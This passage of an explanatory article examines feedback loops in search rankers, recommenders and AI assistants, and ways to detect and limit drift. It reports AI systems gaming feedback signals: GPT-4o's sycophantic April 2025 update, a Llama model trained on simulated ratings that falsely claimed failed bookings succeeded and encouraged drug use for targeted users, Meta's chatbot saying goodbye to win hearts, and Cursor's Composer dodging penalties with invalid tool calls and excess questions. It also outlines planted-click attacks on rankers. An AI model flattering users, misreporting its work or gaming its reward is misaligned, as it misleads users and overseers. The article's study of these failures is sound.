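Yet the average squared error is lower when θ is 1/3. The model then predicts 83% when the real figure is 77%, so it is overconfident. But its predictions also make the coin more one-sided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the overconfidence adds. Retraining never reaches this value because it treats the latest data as fixed.

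Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and best weights must be close together when feedback is weak and the error is strongly convex. With stronger feedback, they may be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable point has the largest error of any available choice, and repeated retraining converges to it when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. An operator who saw the model settle would have no reason to suspect this.

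Even the point with the smallest error may not be what users want. In the coin example, part of the improvement comes from making outcomes more extreme, and nothing in the theory shows whether that is good for anyone.

### Two simulated years of retraining

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated this loop with eight recommenders, using data from 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They retrained each recommender every month for 24 simulated months. They also varied the adoption rate, which is how often people choose from the recommendations instead of on their own.

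Purchases on Amazon generally became more concentrated as adoption of recommendations rose. The Gini coefficient, one measure of concentration, is 0 if every item sells equally and approaches 1 if a single item gets all the sales. With the SpectralCF recommender, the coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everyone always did. Shoppers bought coffee 36% more often at 80% adoption than at 20%, and electrical outlets 86% less often. Concentration grew more slowly over the months, which suggests that it would level off before one item accounted for all purchases.

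The choice of recommender made a big difference. ItemKNN, which suggests items similar to those a person has already chosen, directed more purchases to less popular items. The overall effect on concentration was much smaller on Last.fm.

An earlier simulation, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), found that recommendations made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated overall sales on fewer products. Barlacchi and colleagues also found that, for many recommenders, choices at the end of the two years were more varied under high adoption than under low adoption. But over time, each simulated person's choices became less varied at every adoption rate.

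The recommendations may not have caused all of the narrowing. The tested rates included zero, at which nobody followed a recommendation. When the simulated people chose on their own, they picked mostly from generally popular items and their own past favourites, which could narrow their choices even without recommendations.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A field experiment also provides evidence, though from video recommendations instead of search. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform made short videos in which celebrities told people to go to bed. For about a week, it raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users, with at most one boosted reminder per user.

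The researchers compared 100,000 users from that group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for weeks after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender underestimated some people's interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them celebrity videos, so it collected too little evidence to correct the mistake. They call this an "inaction zone". The reminders produced new evidence, and the recommender responded by showing more celebrity content after the campaign. A search engine that never shows a good page also collects too little evidence to correct its ranking.

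Because the platform assigned users at random, we can be fairly confident that the campaign caused the extra use. The explanation is less certain. The lasting changes in people's feeds support it, but seeing a celebrity could also have changed what people wanted to watch. The experiment doesn't show that people were better off. The recommender may have learned their tastes more accurately, but they used the platform more when it was trying to get them to sleep.

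## When the signal stops measuring satisfaction

If the short-video platform had judged its sleep campaign by minutes watched, it would have counted the campaign as a success. Minutes watched, clicks and long visits are all proxies, measurable signals that stand in for the satisfaction an operator wants. A proxy can be a good guide to satisfaction until a system starts choosing results to raise the proxy.

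Suppose an engine has 100 pages for a query. On 95 of them, people stay longer the more useful the page is, up to a minute. The other five put a poor answer below a long introduction, and people take 90 seconds to find it. If an engineer picks two of the 100 pages at random, the one with longer visits will be the more useful one about nine times in ten. But if the engine ranks pages by visit length, the five pages with poor answers will be the top five results.

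This can happen because an operator misreads the signal, because outsiders produce it artificially, or because the system raises it by changing its users.

### A fault at Bing that looked like progress

Bing's managers had two main long-term goals, to win a larger share of all searches and to earn more revenue per search. During one experiment, a bug gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%.

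Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that people using Bing had to search again to find what they wanted, and clicked more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad. They compare this to a shop that raises its prices and makes more money until its customers leave. If Bing had trusted the number of searches and ad clicks as measures of satisfaction, it would have made its results worse on purpose.

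To find a better measure, they split the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

An experiment can't show whether a change attracts more users, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version. Queries per session should generally fall as results improve, but they also fall when people give up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its overall measure, on the reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

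For example, suppose people normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20 queries. A fault raises queries per session to 2.3 but reduces sessions to 9.6 a month. Total queries rise by 10% to about 22, so an engineer who looked only at that total would release the faulty version, even though sessions fell by 4%.

Sessions per user is still a proxy, since people also return out of habit or because their browser sends them there. It is also slow to measure, because a change in how often people return takes days to appear. Running an experiment for longer may help less than expected. Kohavi and colleagues found that, for several of Bing's key metrics, it did not make the estimated percentage change more precise.

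A jump in revenue can also come from a successful change. A later book with the same title, Kohavi's *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a Bing test of a new layout for ad titles. The test set off an alarm within hours because revenue was suspiciously high, but the 12% increase was genuine. The change was worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone and didn't significantly harm the main measures of user experience. Revenue rose in both tests, so engineers needed other measures to tell the fault from the successful change.

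Even a plain count of clicks can mislead. In another experiment, Microsoft added code that slightly delayed people after they clicked a search result, and the number of recorded clicks went up. The delay gave their browsers more time to report each click before leaving the page, so fewer reports got lost and the count rose without people clicking more.

In all of these tests, people decided what to release, so somebody could ask why the numbers looked odd. A ranker that adjusted its own weights to raise queries per user would have moved towards the faulty results.

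### Pages and clicks aimed at the ranker

Website owners have good reason to learn what raises a page's ranking. If longer visits raise it, the owner of a recipe site can put a story about a childhood holiday above the ingredients so that readers take longer to reach them.

According to notes of a 2025 call published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Google's Pandu Nayak gave two reasons for not simply predicting clicks: they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for a better user experience. The second problem would remain even if everyone clicked honestly.

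Nayak's example of manipulation involved links instead of clicks. A Google signal called Anchor measured a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it. Advertisers built content farms, which are large websites full of useless material, to appear in search results and show ads to visitors. Google's engineers had to develop new signals in response. He also said that Google drops some signals because they become less effective as the internet changes.

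Adaptation can also be useful. As phones became more popular, Google told website developers that it would rank sites designed for phones highly in searches from phones. Owners who redesigned their sites to rank better presumably made them easier to read too. The trouble starts when owners can raise the signal more easily without helping the reader, as they often can by hiding an answer instead of improving it.

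Outsiders can also fake clicks to mislead ranking programs that learn during use. *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir, 2025) tested this in a simulation based on film ratings. Planted responses in fewer than 3% of rounds were enough to make two well-known programs recommend the attacker's chosen films more often than better-liked ones. The paper also proves that the number of planted responses needed grows very slowly as the number of searches increases, so a long period of honest use doesn't necessarily repair the damage.

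The simulation had only ten films and no system for detecting false clicks, so the percentage doesn't measure how vulnerable a real search engine is. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also point out that people might plant clicks with good intentions, such as promoting socially useful material that few would otherwise choose.

An older test was much more reassuring. Dou and colleagues added 100 million false clicks to one unclicked page for each of 5,000 queries, half of their training set. The ranker trained on this data scored only 0.005 lower, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order, and still did better than one trained on human labels.

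The results differ partly because the systems learn differently. Dou and colleagues trained their ranker once, on pairs of pages, so a page with 100 million extra clicks counted as better than its rivals but not as 100 million times better. In a simple table of counts, that page would have gone to the top. The researchers also chose the pages at random, so the false clicks didn't consistently favour any kind of page, whereas a real cheat would promote pages that have something in common. And they scored the ranker on other queries, so the test couldn't show what happened to the pages with false clicks.

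### Making users easier to predict

A system that predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions, but also by changing its users, for example by narrowing their interests or driving away those who are hard to predict. This is a case of auto-induced distributional shift. Krueger and colleagues consider it a kind of cheating in a news recommender, because the system has changed the task instead of getting better at it.

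Such changes aren't always bad. If a program warns drivers about collisions and they brake in time, its predictions turn out wrong because the warnings worked.

Krueger and colleagues focused mainly on the incentive to change users, which exists whenever changing them would improve the system's score. The incentive is hidden if the learning program doesn't act on it, perhaps because the program optimizes only for the present click and doesn't account for how today's results affect tomorrow's users. An operator might think such a program is safe, but a change in the training procedure can cause it to act on the incentive even if its goal stays the same.

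They tested this with a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses to "cooperate" or "defect", and its reward depends on both its current and previous choices.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A program that always defects therefore averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating stands for giving up some accuracy now to get more predictable users later. The researchers set the program to maximise only its current-round score, so it should defect, and it fails the test if it learns to cooperate.

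Learners trained the ordinary way almost always passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method for finding good settings. It trains a group of learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. With large groups, the learners often ended up cooperating.

Each learner still optimised only for immediate reward, but the copying step could favour behaviour whose benefits came later. Suppose one learner happens to cooperate for ten rounds while the others defect. It finishes with a better score, so the method copies it, and cooperation spreads. This can happen even if the method compares scores after every round, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time and so tends to score 0, while habitual defectors score −0.5.

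Q-learning, another learning method, can have the same effect as copying. In three of five runs, a single Q-learning program kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, even though it too optimised only the current reward. The program usually repeated its previous choice, so cooperation tended to follow earlier cooperation, which brings better rewards. As a result, its estimates for the two choices stayed close together.

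Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and they became less likely to return if the top article didn't match their interests. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps there was typically only one type of user left.

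Recommenders trained with the copying method changed users more than ordinary ones did only when they predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level, they changed users less. A weak system may therefore pass a test that a stronger version would fail. Rotating the learners among different groups of users prevented most of the problem in the game but didn't work well in the news simulation.

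The researchers designed their simulated users to change, so the experiment shows that the training procedure can matter but doesn't measure how much real users change. The same risk could arise in a search engine without population-based training. Engineers often try several rankers on different groups of users, keep the one with the best results and build the next version from it. If each group stays with one ranker for a month, a ranker that makes its users more predictable will benefit later in the month because their behaviour is easier to predict. The engineers could then choose that ranker without knowing why its results were better.

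### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

AI assistants also learn from their users' reactions, and the best-known failure happened at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter people or agree with them when it shouldn't. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

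OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each scoring an answer for something such as correctness, safety or whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a new signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64, even though the answers haven't changed and neither signal has become less accurate.

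OpenAI said in an early assessment that the thumbs feedback from users had "likely" amplified the shift. Other parts of the update, including its use of memory and newer data, may also have contributed. The company didn't publish a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much difference it made.

People at OpenAI reviewed the new ChatGPT model and decided to release it. Most offline tests looked good, and so did A/B tests with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it went ahead because users seemed to like the model.

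The human review failed partly because it relied on nearly the same information as the training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs feedback, which answers people prefer and how much they use the model. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, training on that feedback will produce a flattering model, and people will then favour that model in the A/B test. The expert testers were useful because they judged the answers differently.

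By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days was enough to affect many people.

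### How much sycophancy comes from feedback

Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on preference training, in which a model learns to give the kinds of answers people preferred in comparisons. According to the mathematical analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training increases sycophancy if agreeable answers are more common among a model's highly rated answers than among its answers in general. For instance, if 30% of all answers flatter the user but 45% of the best-rated ones do, a model that learns to imitate the best-rated ones will flatter people more often.

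That condition doesn't always hold. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of training. Its three benchmarks measured whether a model abandons a right answer under pressure, echoes people's opinions, or protects people's self-image when they ask for advice.

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which a model learns from examples of good answers, sycophancy was already at least 92% as high in every comparison as it was after preference training.

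This is strong evidence against blaming preference training for all sycophancy, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's account. Yang and colleagues studied models trained on prepared sets of comparisons, while OpenAI added thumbs data from people using its product. OpenAI was also explaining why a model became more sycophantic, not where its sycophancy first came from. Tülu 3, for example, already echoed people's opinions 85% of the time before preference training raised the figure to 92%.

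### Training on simulated users

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested a more extreme version of the same problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

In one setting, a simulated user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see what the tool had done, and they tended to give bad ratings when the assistant reported the error. After training, the assistant often said the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as taking drugs, and the assistant learned to provide it.

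In the second setting, the model learned to give harmful encouragement even though the researchers made only 2% of users likely to reward it. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions, and gave everyone else sensible advice. An average over all users would hardly show the problem, and the trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

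Safeguards helped in some settings but not in others. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk people out of their trips, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The researchers ran this cycle of feedback and retraining in a laboratory and didn't release the models to the public. They programmed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the study doesn't measure how many real people would. But it shows that a small group can be enough if the model can identify its members. The models are old and small by current standards, though the researchers saw similar results with larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

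### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta tried something similar with real users, with much milder results. People using its Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a message. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a program on a million messages to predict which would get a heart. They then used its predictions as a reward when training a larger model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

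Hearts seemed a sensible signal. People who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. The program also predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the model that Meta had tested on users, the predicted and actual changes in hearts had a correlation of 0.95.

Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in how much weight they gave to hearts, then randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

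| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from another program, which Meta trained on expert judgements. The 28% gain is also small in absolute terms, from about 10 hearts per 10,000 messages to about 13.

The model said goodbye more often because people tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing.

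This resembles the problem with treating the last click as a success. A user's choice to end a conversation may be good evidence of satisfaction, but the ending is much weaker evidence when the model has learned to cause it.

Meta couldn't have foreseen this from the correlation of 0.95. It was measured on versions that nobody had trained to get hearts, and it only showed that the program could predict hearts. The program's predictions were still broadly right after the new training, since hearts did go up, but a heart had become a less reliable sign that the conversation had been useful.

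Meta's researchers trained three fixed versions of the model on past reactions and tested them, so the model did not update while people used it. They found the version with the smaller weight to be a reasonable compromise, with little loss of helpfulness and no obvious repetitive goodbyes.

### Coding models that retrain within hours

The coding tool Cursor came much closer to a system that updates itself. Its Tab model suggests the next change to a program as the programmer types, and the programmer can press a key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trained Tab on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The company released new versions throughout the day, and releasing each version and collecting data on it took between one and a half and two hours.

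In a simplified example of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. Cursor's real reward was more complicated and also took account of a suggestion's length.

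The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 in the same situations and they would still accept about 30. Programmers would benefit by having to ignore only about 49 bad suggestions instead of 70. Jain reports no unwanted behaviour.

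In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Cursor collected billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) from people's use of the current version, turned their reactions into rewards and adjusted the model's weights. It then tested the new version and released it if there was no significant drop in quality. Cursor could release a new version this way as often as every five hours.

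Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a person approved each version. The model learned in rounds, with a check before each release, so it wasn't changing freely while people used it. But a new version every five hours leaves far less time for human judgement than OpenAI had in April 2025.

In A/B tests, the training made people 2.28% more likely to keep the model's changes to their code and 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply. It also produced two kinds of unwanted behaviour.

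The first involved tools, which Composer uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool request, so these requests never earned a negative reward, and Composer started making them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Training probably made ordinary attempts at hard tasks less likely by penalising the ones that failed. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid requests as failures. A click model that leaves out searches without clicks has a similar problem, since a change that makes dissatisfied people leave without clicking could improve its estimates.

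The second problem was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the changes Composer made to people's code, so the model could avoid a penalty for a risky change by asking a question instead. Some questions are useful, especially when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. The share of responses that changed any code began to fall sharply, which engineers noticed while monitoring the model, and they changed the reward.

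Tab's reward also lets the model avoid a penalty by doing nothing, which the engineers intended. A programmer who is typing loses little if no suggestion appears, but someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug needs the work done. The same kind of reward can therefore be sensible in one product and harmful in another.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has more ways to exploit its reward in real use but is less likely to succeed, because people trying to finish their work won't put up with a model that cheats. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must make the model better. This is true, but the hard part is designing a reward that captures what users want. Many of ChatGPT's users liked the flattering model, even though they were also using it in real life.

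The argument is more convincing for code, because a programmer can often run it and see whether it works. But Composer usually got its feedback within an hour of suggesting a change, and a programmer might keep the code without complaint, then discover a serious fault a month later. Cursor expected feedback to become less frequent but clearer as its models took on longer tasks, since people would be judging finished work instead of a single change.

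## Detecting drift and limiting it

Cursor's engineers noticed that Composer was asking too many questions because they tracked how often it changed any code, as well as its reward. Search engineers can compare their results with something that recent clicks can't alter, such as human ratings or an old copy of the ranker, and can limit how much each update changes the ranking. Each of these safeguards has drawbacks and misses some kinds of drift.

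### Human ratings as a fixed reference

An operator can choose a fixed set of queries and pay people to rate the results at regular intervals. If clicks go up while ratings go down, the ranker may be learning to favour results that attract clicks over results that help people.

Raters should score results from the current ranker and from a saved copy of an old one in the same week. News reports that deserved a high score just after an earthquake may deserve a low one two months later, and scoring both rankings together keeps such changes in the world from being mistaken for drift.

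The operator should also keep comparing new versions with the same old copy, because drift can be too slow to detect from one version to the next. When Google's expert Edward Fox measured the effect of less user data, his margin of error was 0.117 points. If an engine with the same margin got worse by 0.05 points a month, comparing each month with the one before would probably never reveal the decline. After a year the loss would be 0.6 points, more than Google would lose by removing Wikipedia. A comparison with the original ranker would show a loss larger than the margin of error in about the third month.

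Ratings are expensive, and they reflect the raters' mistakes. Google's raters, for example, tend to undervalue fresh results. If a ranker learns from users that a new page is better than a long-popular one, the ratings may make a real improvement look like drift.

Ratings also become less useful as a check when engineers train ranking components on them. Oard called this "teaching to the test" and listed NavBoost and two machine-learning models, RankBrain and DeepRank, among the Google components that learn partly from ratings. Google could set aside some queries for testing, which would show whether a component had adapted only to the training queries. But if raters undervalue fresh pages, they would do so on the test queries too, and the test wouldn't reveal the bias. A 2021 Google document that Oard quotes told staff to treat the rating score as an approximation and to use other measures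 to look for real value to users.

### Keeping some traffic on an old or random ranking

An operator can keep 1% of users on a frozen ranker, with its weights and table of clicks as they were in January. By June, the difference between these users and everyone else reflects the combined effect of five months of updates, which separate tests of each update might not reveal.

The users on the frozen ranker miss any improvements, and their results for recent events get steadily worse. This also makes the comparison harder to interpret. If the updates help a lot with news and do slight damage elsewhere, the live ranker will do better overall and the damage will stay hidden. Comparing the two rankers separately on news queries and on other queries would help reveal it.

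A frozen ranker also can't reveal a mistake already present in January. In the earlier example, the worse of the two pages stayed first because of its position. If it was first in January, both groups would still see it first in June.

A search engine can detect this kind of mistake by randomly swapping the two results in a small share of searches. If the better page satisfies 70% of people and the other satisfies 50%, the engine needs about 47 searches with the better page first to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it swaps the results in 1% of searches, that takes about 4,700 searches in total. A query typed 1,000 times a day would reach that total within five days, but one typed ten times a day would take more than 15 months.

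The harm to users is small in this case. If the better page was already first, swapping would lose 12 useful clicks per 100 swapped searches, or about one per 1,000 searches overall. Shuffling a whole page of results would do more harm, because some people would get a poor page first and a good one too far down to see.

### Why a short A/B test can miss a loop

An A/B test of a new ranker often lasts only a few weeks, but a feedback loop can take months to build up. The two versions may also learn from the same log, so each affects the other.

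Suppose a page with a catchy title gets 10% of the clicks for a query under the current ranker, which doesn't learn from clicks. Under a new ranker that learns from them, the page's share each month is 2 percentage points plus nine-tenths of its share in the previous month's log. In the first month, its share is 2 + 9 = 11%, which looks almost harmless. If the company released the new ranker to everyone, the share would be 2 + 9.9 = 11.9% in the second month and would keep rising towards 20%.

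| How the company uses the new ranker | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases it to everyone | 11.0% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| Tests it on 1% of users, with a separate log | 11.0% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| Tests it on 1% of users, with a shared log | 11.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |

With a shared log, even a year-long test would miss the loop, because 99% of the searches the new ranker learns from come from users of the old one. A separate log solves that problem, but the test still has to run for months.

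If the old ranker also learns from the shared log, the test can change the search results it produces. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a field experiment on a large recommendation system in which users of one version engaged more with recently published content. Their behaviour went into the shared training data, so the comparison version also learned from it. Sharing data can make two versions look more alike than they would be if each served everyone.

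Brennan (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, calls this "symbiosis bias" and presents evidence of it from a large A/B test on a global recommender. The paper also simulates three remedies. One assigns users to versions in clusters instead of individually, another trains each version only on data from its own users, and the third divides the items as well as the users. All three reduced the bias somewhat but introduced new problems. For example, if 1% of users test a ranker that learns only from them, it has a hundredth of the data it would have after release, and may look worse for that reason alone.

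*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the shared data but weighting it, so that each version trains on a mixture like the one it would have produced on its own. This uses the data more efficiently if the weights are accurate. But weighting can't supply behaviour that hasn't happened yet. In the example above, no user has seen the ranking that the new version would produce after a year, so there are no clicks on it to weight.

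Longer tests have drawbacks. Some users spend months with the worse version, and engineers wait longer for an answer. Users who replace their phones or clear their cookies may also end up in a different group. Kohavi and colleagues' experience at Bing suggests that extra months won't necessarily make the estimates more precise. Long tests are therefore most useful for changes to how a ranker learns, where a feedback loop is the main worry.

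### Data windows and rollback

Deleting old clicks, as NavBoost does after 13 months, stops them from affecting the ranking directly, but the ranking they produced can still affect which results users click next.

In the example above, the new ranker uses only one month of data, and the page's share still climbs towards 20%. If a burst of false clicks then raises its recorded share from 20% to 40% for one month, those clicks leave the data a month later, but by then the page is higher in the results and has attracted real clicks. Its share is still about 31% after six months and 26% after a year. A short window limits how long the engine keeps bad data, but the engine still learns from clicks that its own rankings influenced.

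A rollback replaces a faulty version with an earlier one. OpenAI did this with its flattering GPT-4o model in about a day. For a search engine, restoring the old weights may not be enough. If engineers don't also restore the table of clicks, the old ranker will use clicks people made on the faulty rankings, and the next round of training may reproduce the fault. Engineers therefore need saved copies of the table and a record of which ranker produced the results for each click.

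Restoring an older table also discards legitimate evidence. A copy from last month has no clicks on last week's news. If results have been getting slightly worse for a year, there may be no obvious version to go back to. Rollback works best for sudden faults, and other safeguards are needed to detect slow ones.

### Updates that stay close to the old ranking

Engineers can also build caution into the training itself. Weighting clicks by propensity is right on average, but with little data it can produce a ranker that is much worse than the one it replaces. Oosterhuis and de Rijke had earlier developed a way to choose safely between a general ranker and one that learns each query separately. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, went further by changing what the training program maximises:

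score = Û − √[(Z/N) × ((1 − δ)/δ) × d₂].

- Û is the new ranking's estimated benefit per search, based on weighted clicks.
- N is the number of logged searches.
- Z is the total attention a results page gets, found by adding up the propensities of its positions.
- δ (delta) is the accepted chance that the new ranking's true benefit is below the score.
- d₂ measures how differently the two rankings divide attention among pages. For each page, the program squares its share of attention under the new ranking and divides by its share under the old one. It adds up the results and averages them over queries. If the rankings divide attention identically, d₂ is 1.

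The part after the minus sign is a penalty for moving away from the old ranking. It shrinks as N grows, so the program can make bigger changes when it has more evidence.

In the two-page example, everyone looks at the first result and 40% look at the second, so Z is 1.4. With the worse page first, the benefit is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.78 useful clicks per search. Swapping the pages raises the benefit to 0.90 and gives a d₂ of 1.9. The table shows the scores for δ = 0.05, assuming the estimates of benefit are exactly right.

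| Logged searches | Score for the old order | Score for the swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The program keeps the old order after 100 searches and has switched by 1,000. The turning point is about 265.

*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), a collection of later work on the subject, describes the method as guaranteeing a ranker at least as good as the old one. The formula alone gives a weaker assurance. After 1,000 searches, the lower limit on the swapped order's true benefit, at 95% confidence, is 0.68, while the old order's benefit is 0.78. The limit doesn't reach 0.78 until about 3,500 searches, so an operator who wanted strong evidence of improvement before each release would have to wait until then.

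In simulations, the method avoided most of the damage. Gupta and colleagues trained an old ranker on 3% of the human labels in three datasets, simulated clicks on its top five results, and trained new rankers on those clicks.

| Ranker | Yahoo | Microsoft | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranker | 0.677 | 0.435 | 0.635 |
| Weighted clicks, 400 searches | 0.659 | 0.389 | 0.576 |
| With the penalty, 400 searches | 0.677 | 0.434 | 0.635 |
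| Weighted clicks, a billion searches | 0.730 | 0.481 | 0.706 |
| With the penalty, a billion searches | 0.730 | 0.480 | 0.706 |

The penalty barely worsened the new rankers' results in the long run. With it, they caught up with the old ranker after 125 to 400 searches, compared with 1,100 to 11,000 without it. They still did worse than the old ranker at the very beginning, because the program had to estimate the old ranker's behaviour from the log.

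The formula assumes that people click as the examination model describes. *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024) extends it to cover trust bias, but it still fails if people behave in some other way. The paper therefore adds a second method, proximal ranking policy optimization, which requires no assumptions about users.

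This method limits the reward for moving a page. For example, engineers might set the limit at 1.15 times the weight that the ranking score gives the page's old position. With one standard set of weights, the program then gains nothing more by moving a page from eighth place past sixth, or from fourth past third. Similar limits apply when it moves pages down.

To test both methods, the researchers simulated users who tended to click bad results and avoid good ones. The second method's losses stayed within about 12% on the Yahoo data, 10% on the Microsoft data and 20% on the Istella data. The penalty method got much worse as clicks accumulated, because its penalty shrank while the clicks remained misleading.

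The second method blocks large improvements as well as large losses. Gupta and colleagues suggest loosening the limits as data accumulates, but the limits stayed fixed in the test with hostile users. Loosening them would eventually remove the protection there too.

Both methods compare a new ranker with the one before it, so many small changes can still add up. If each update can raise a page's weight by 15%, five updates can double it. An operator could prevent this by comparing every update with a fixed earlier ranker, though that would also slow down useful learning. Neither method measures whether a page deserved its clicks. The penalty guards against relying on too few clicks, so it may not hold back a page that gets plenty because of a catchy title.

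### Signals that engineers can read

When a ranking goes wrong, engineers can find the cause more easily if they shaped its signals by hand, as they did most of Google's. Hyung-Jin Kim named RankBrain and DeepRank as exceptions in a 2025 call, according to notes on the U.S. Department of Justice's website. Those two models are hard to interpret, but engineers can inspect and adjust many of Google's other signals separately.

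For example, when an early click signal reinforced Google's ranking for "currency conversion", an engineer could correct that signal for result position without retraining the rest of the system. If a single large model had learned the same bias, there might have been no obvious part to fix. Kim said that Microsoft had this problem because it used machine learning to build very complex systems, and he considered Google's approach a big advantage over Bing. He was describing a competitor's system from the outside, so his account is weak evidence about Bing.

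Readable signals take a lot of work. Google worked constantly on its measure of how well a page matches a query, from the start until about five years before the call. Kim also described extensive work on the thresholds for showing a self-help box to people who search about suicide, where a mistake could be serious. An engine that used only signals people could fully understand would also lose much of what neural models can learn about the meaning of rare queries.

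Google has tried to get some of both benefits with eDeepRank, a system that attempts to split a language model's signals into more transparent components. Kim knew little about its details, and the notes don't show how well it works.

Engineers can also read a signal without knowing whether it measures the right thing. They may see that a page rose because of long visits, but they still have to open the page to learn whether it was useful or just made the answer hard to find. Readability makes drift easier to trace and repair once someone notices it.

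### What European law requires

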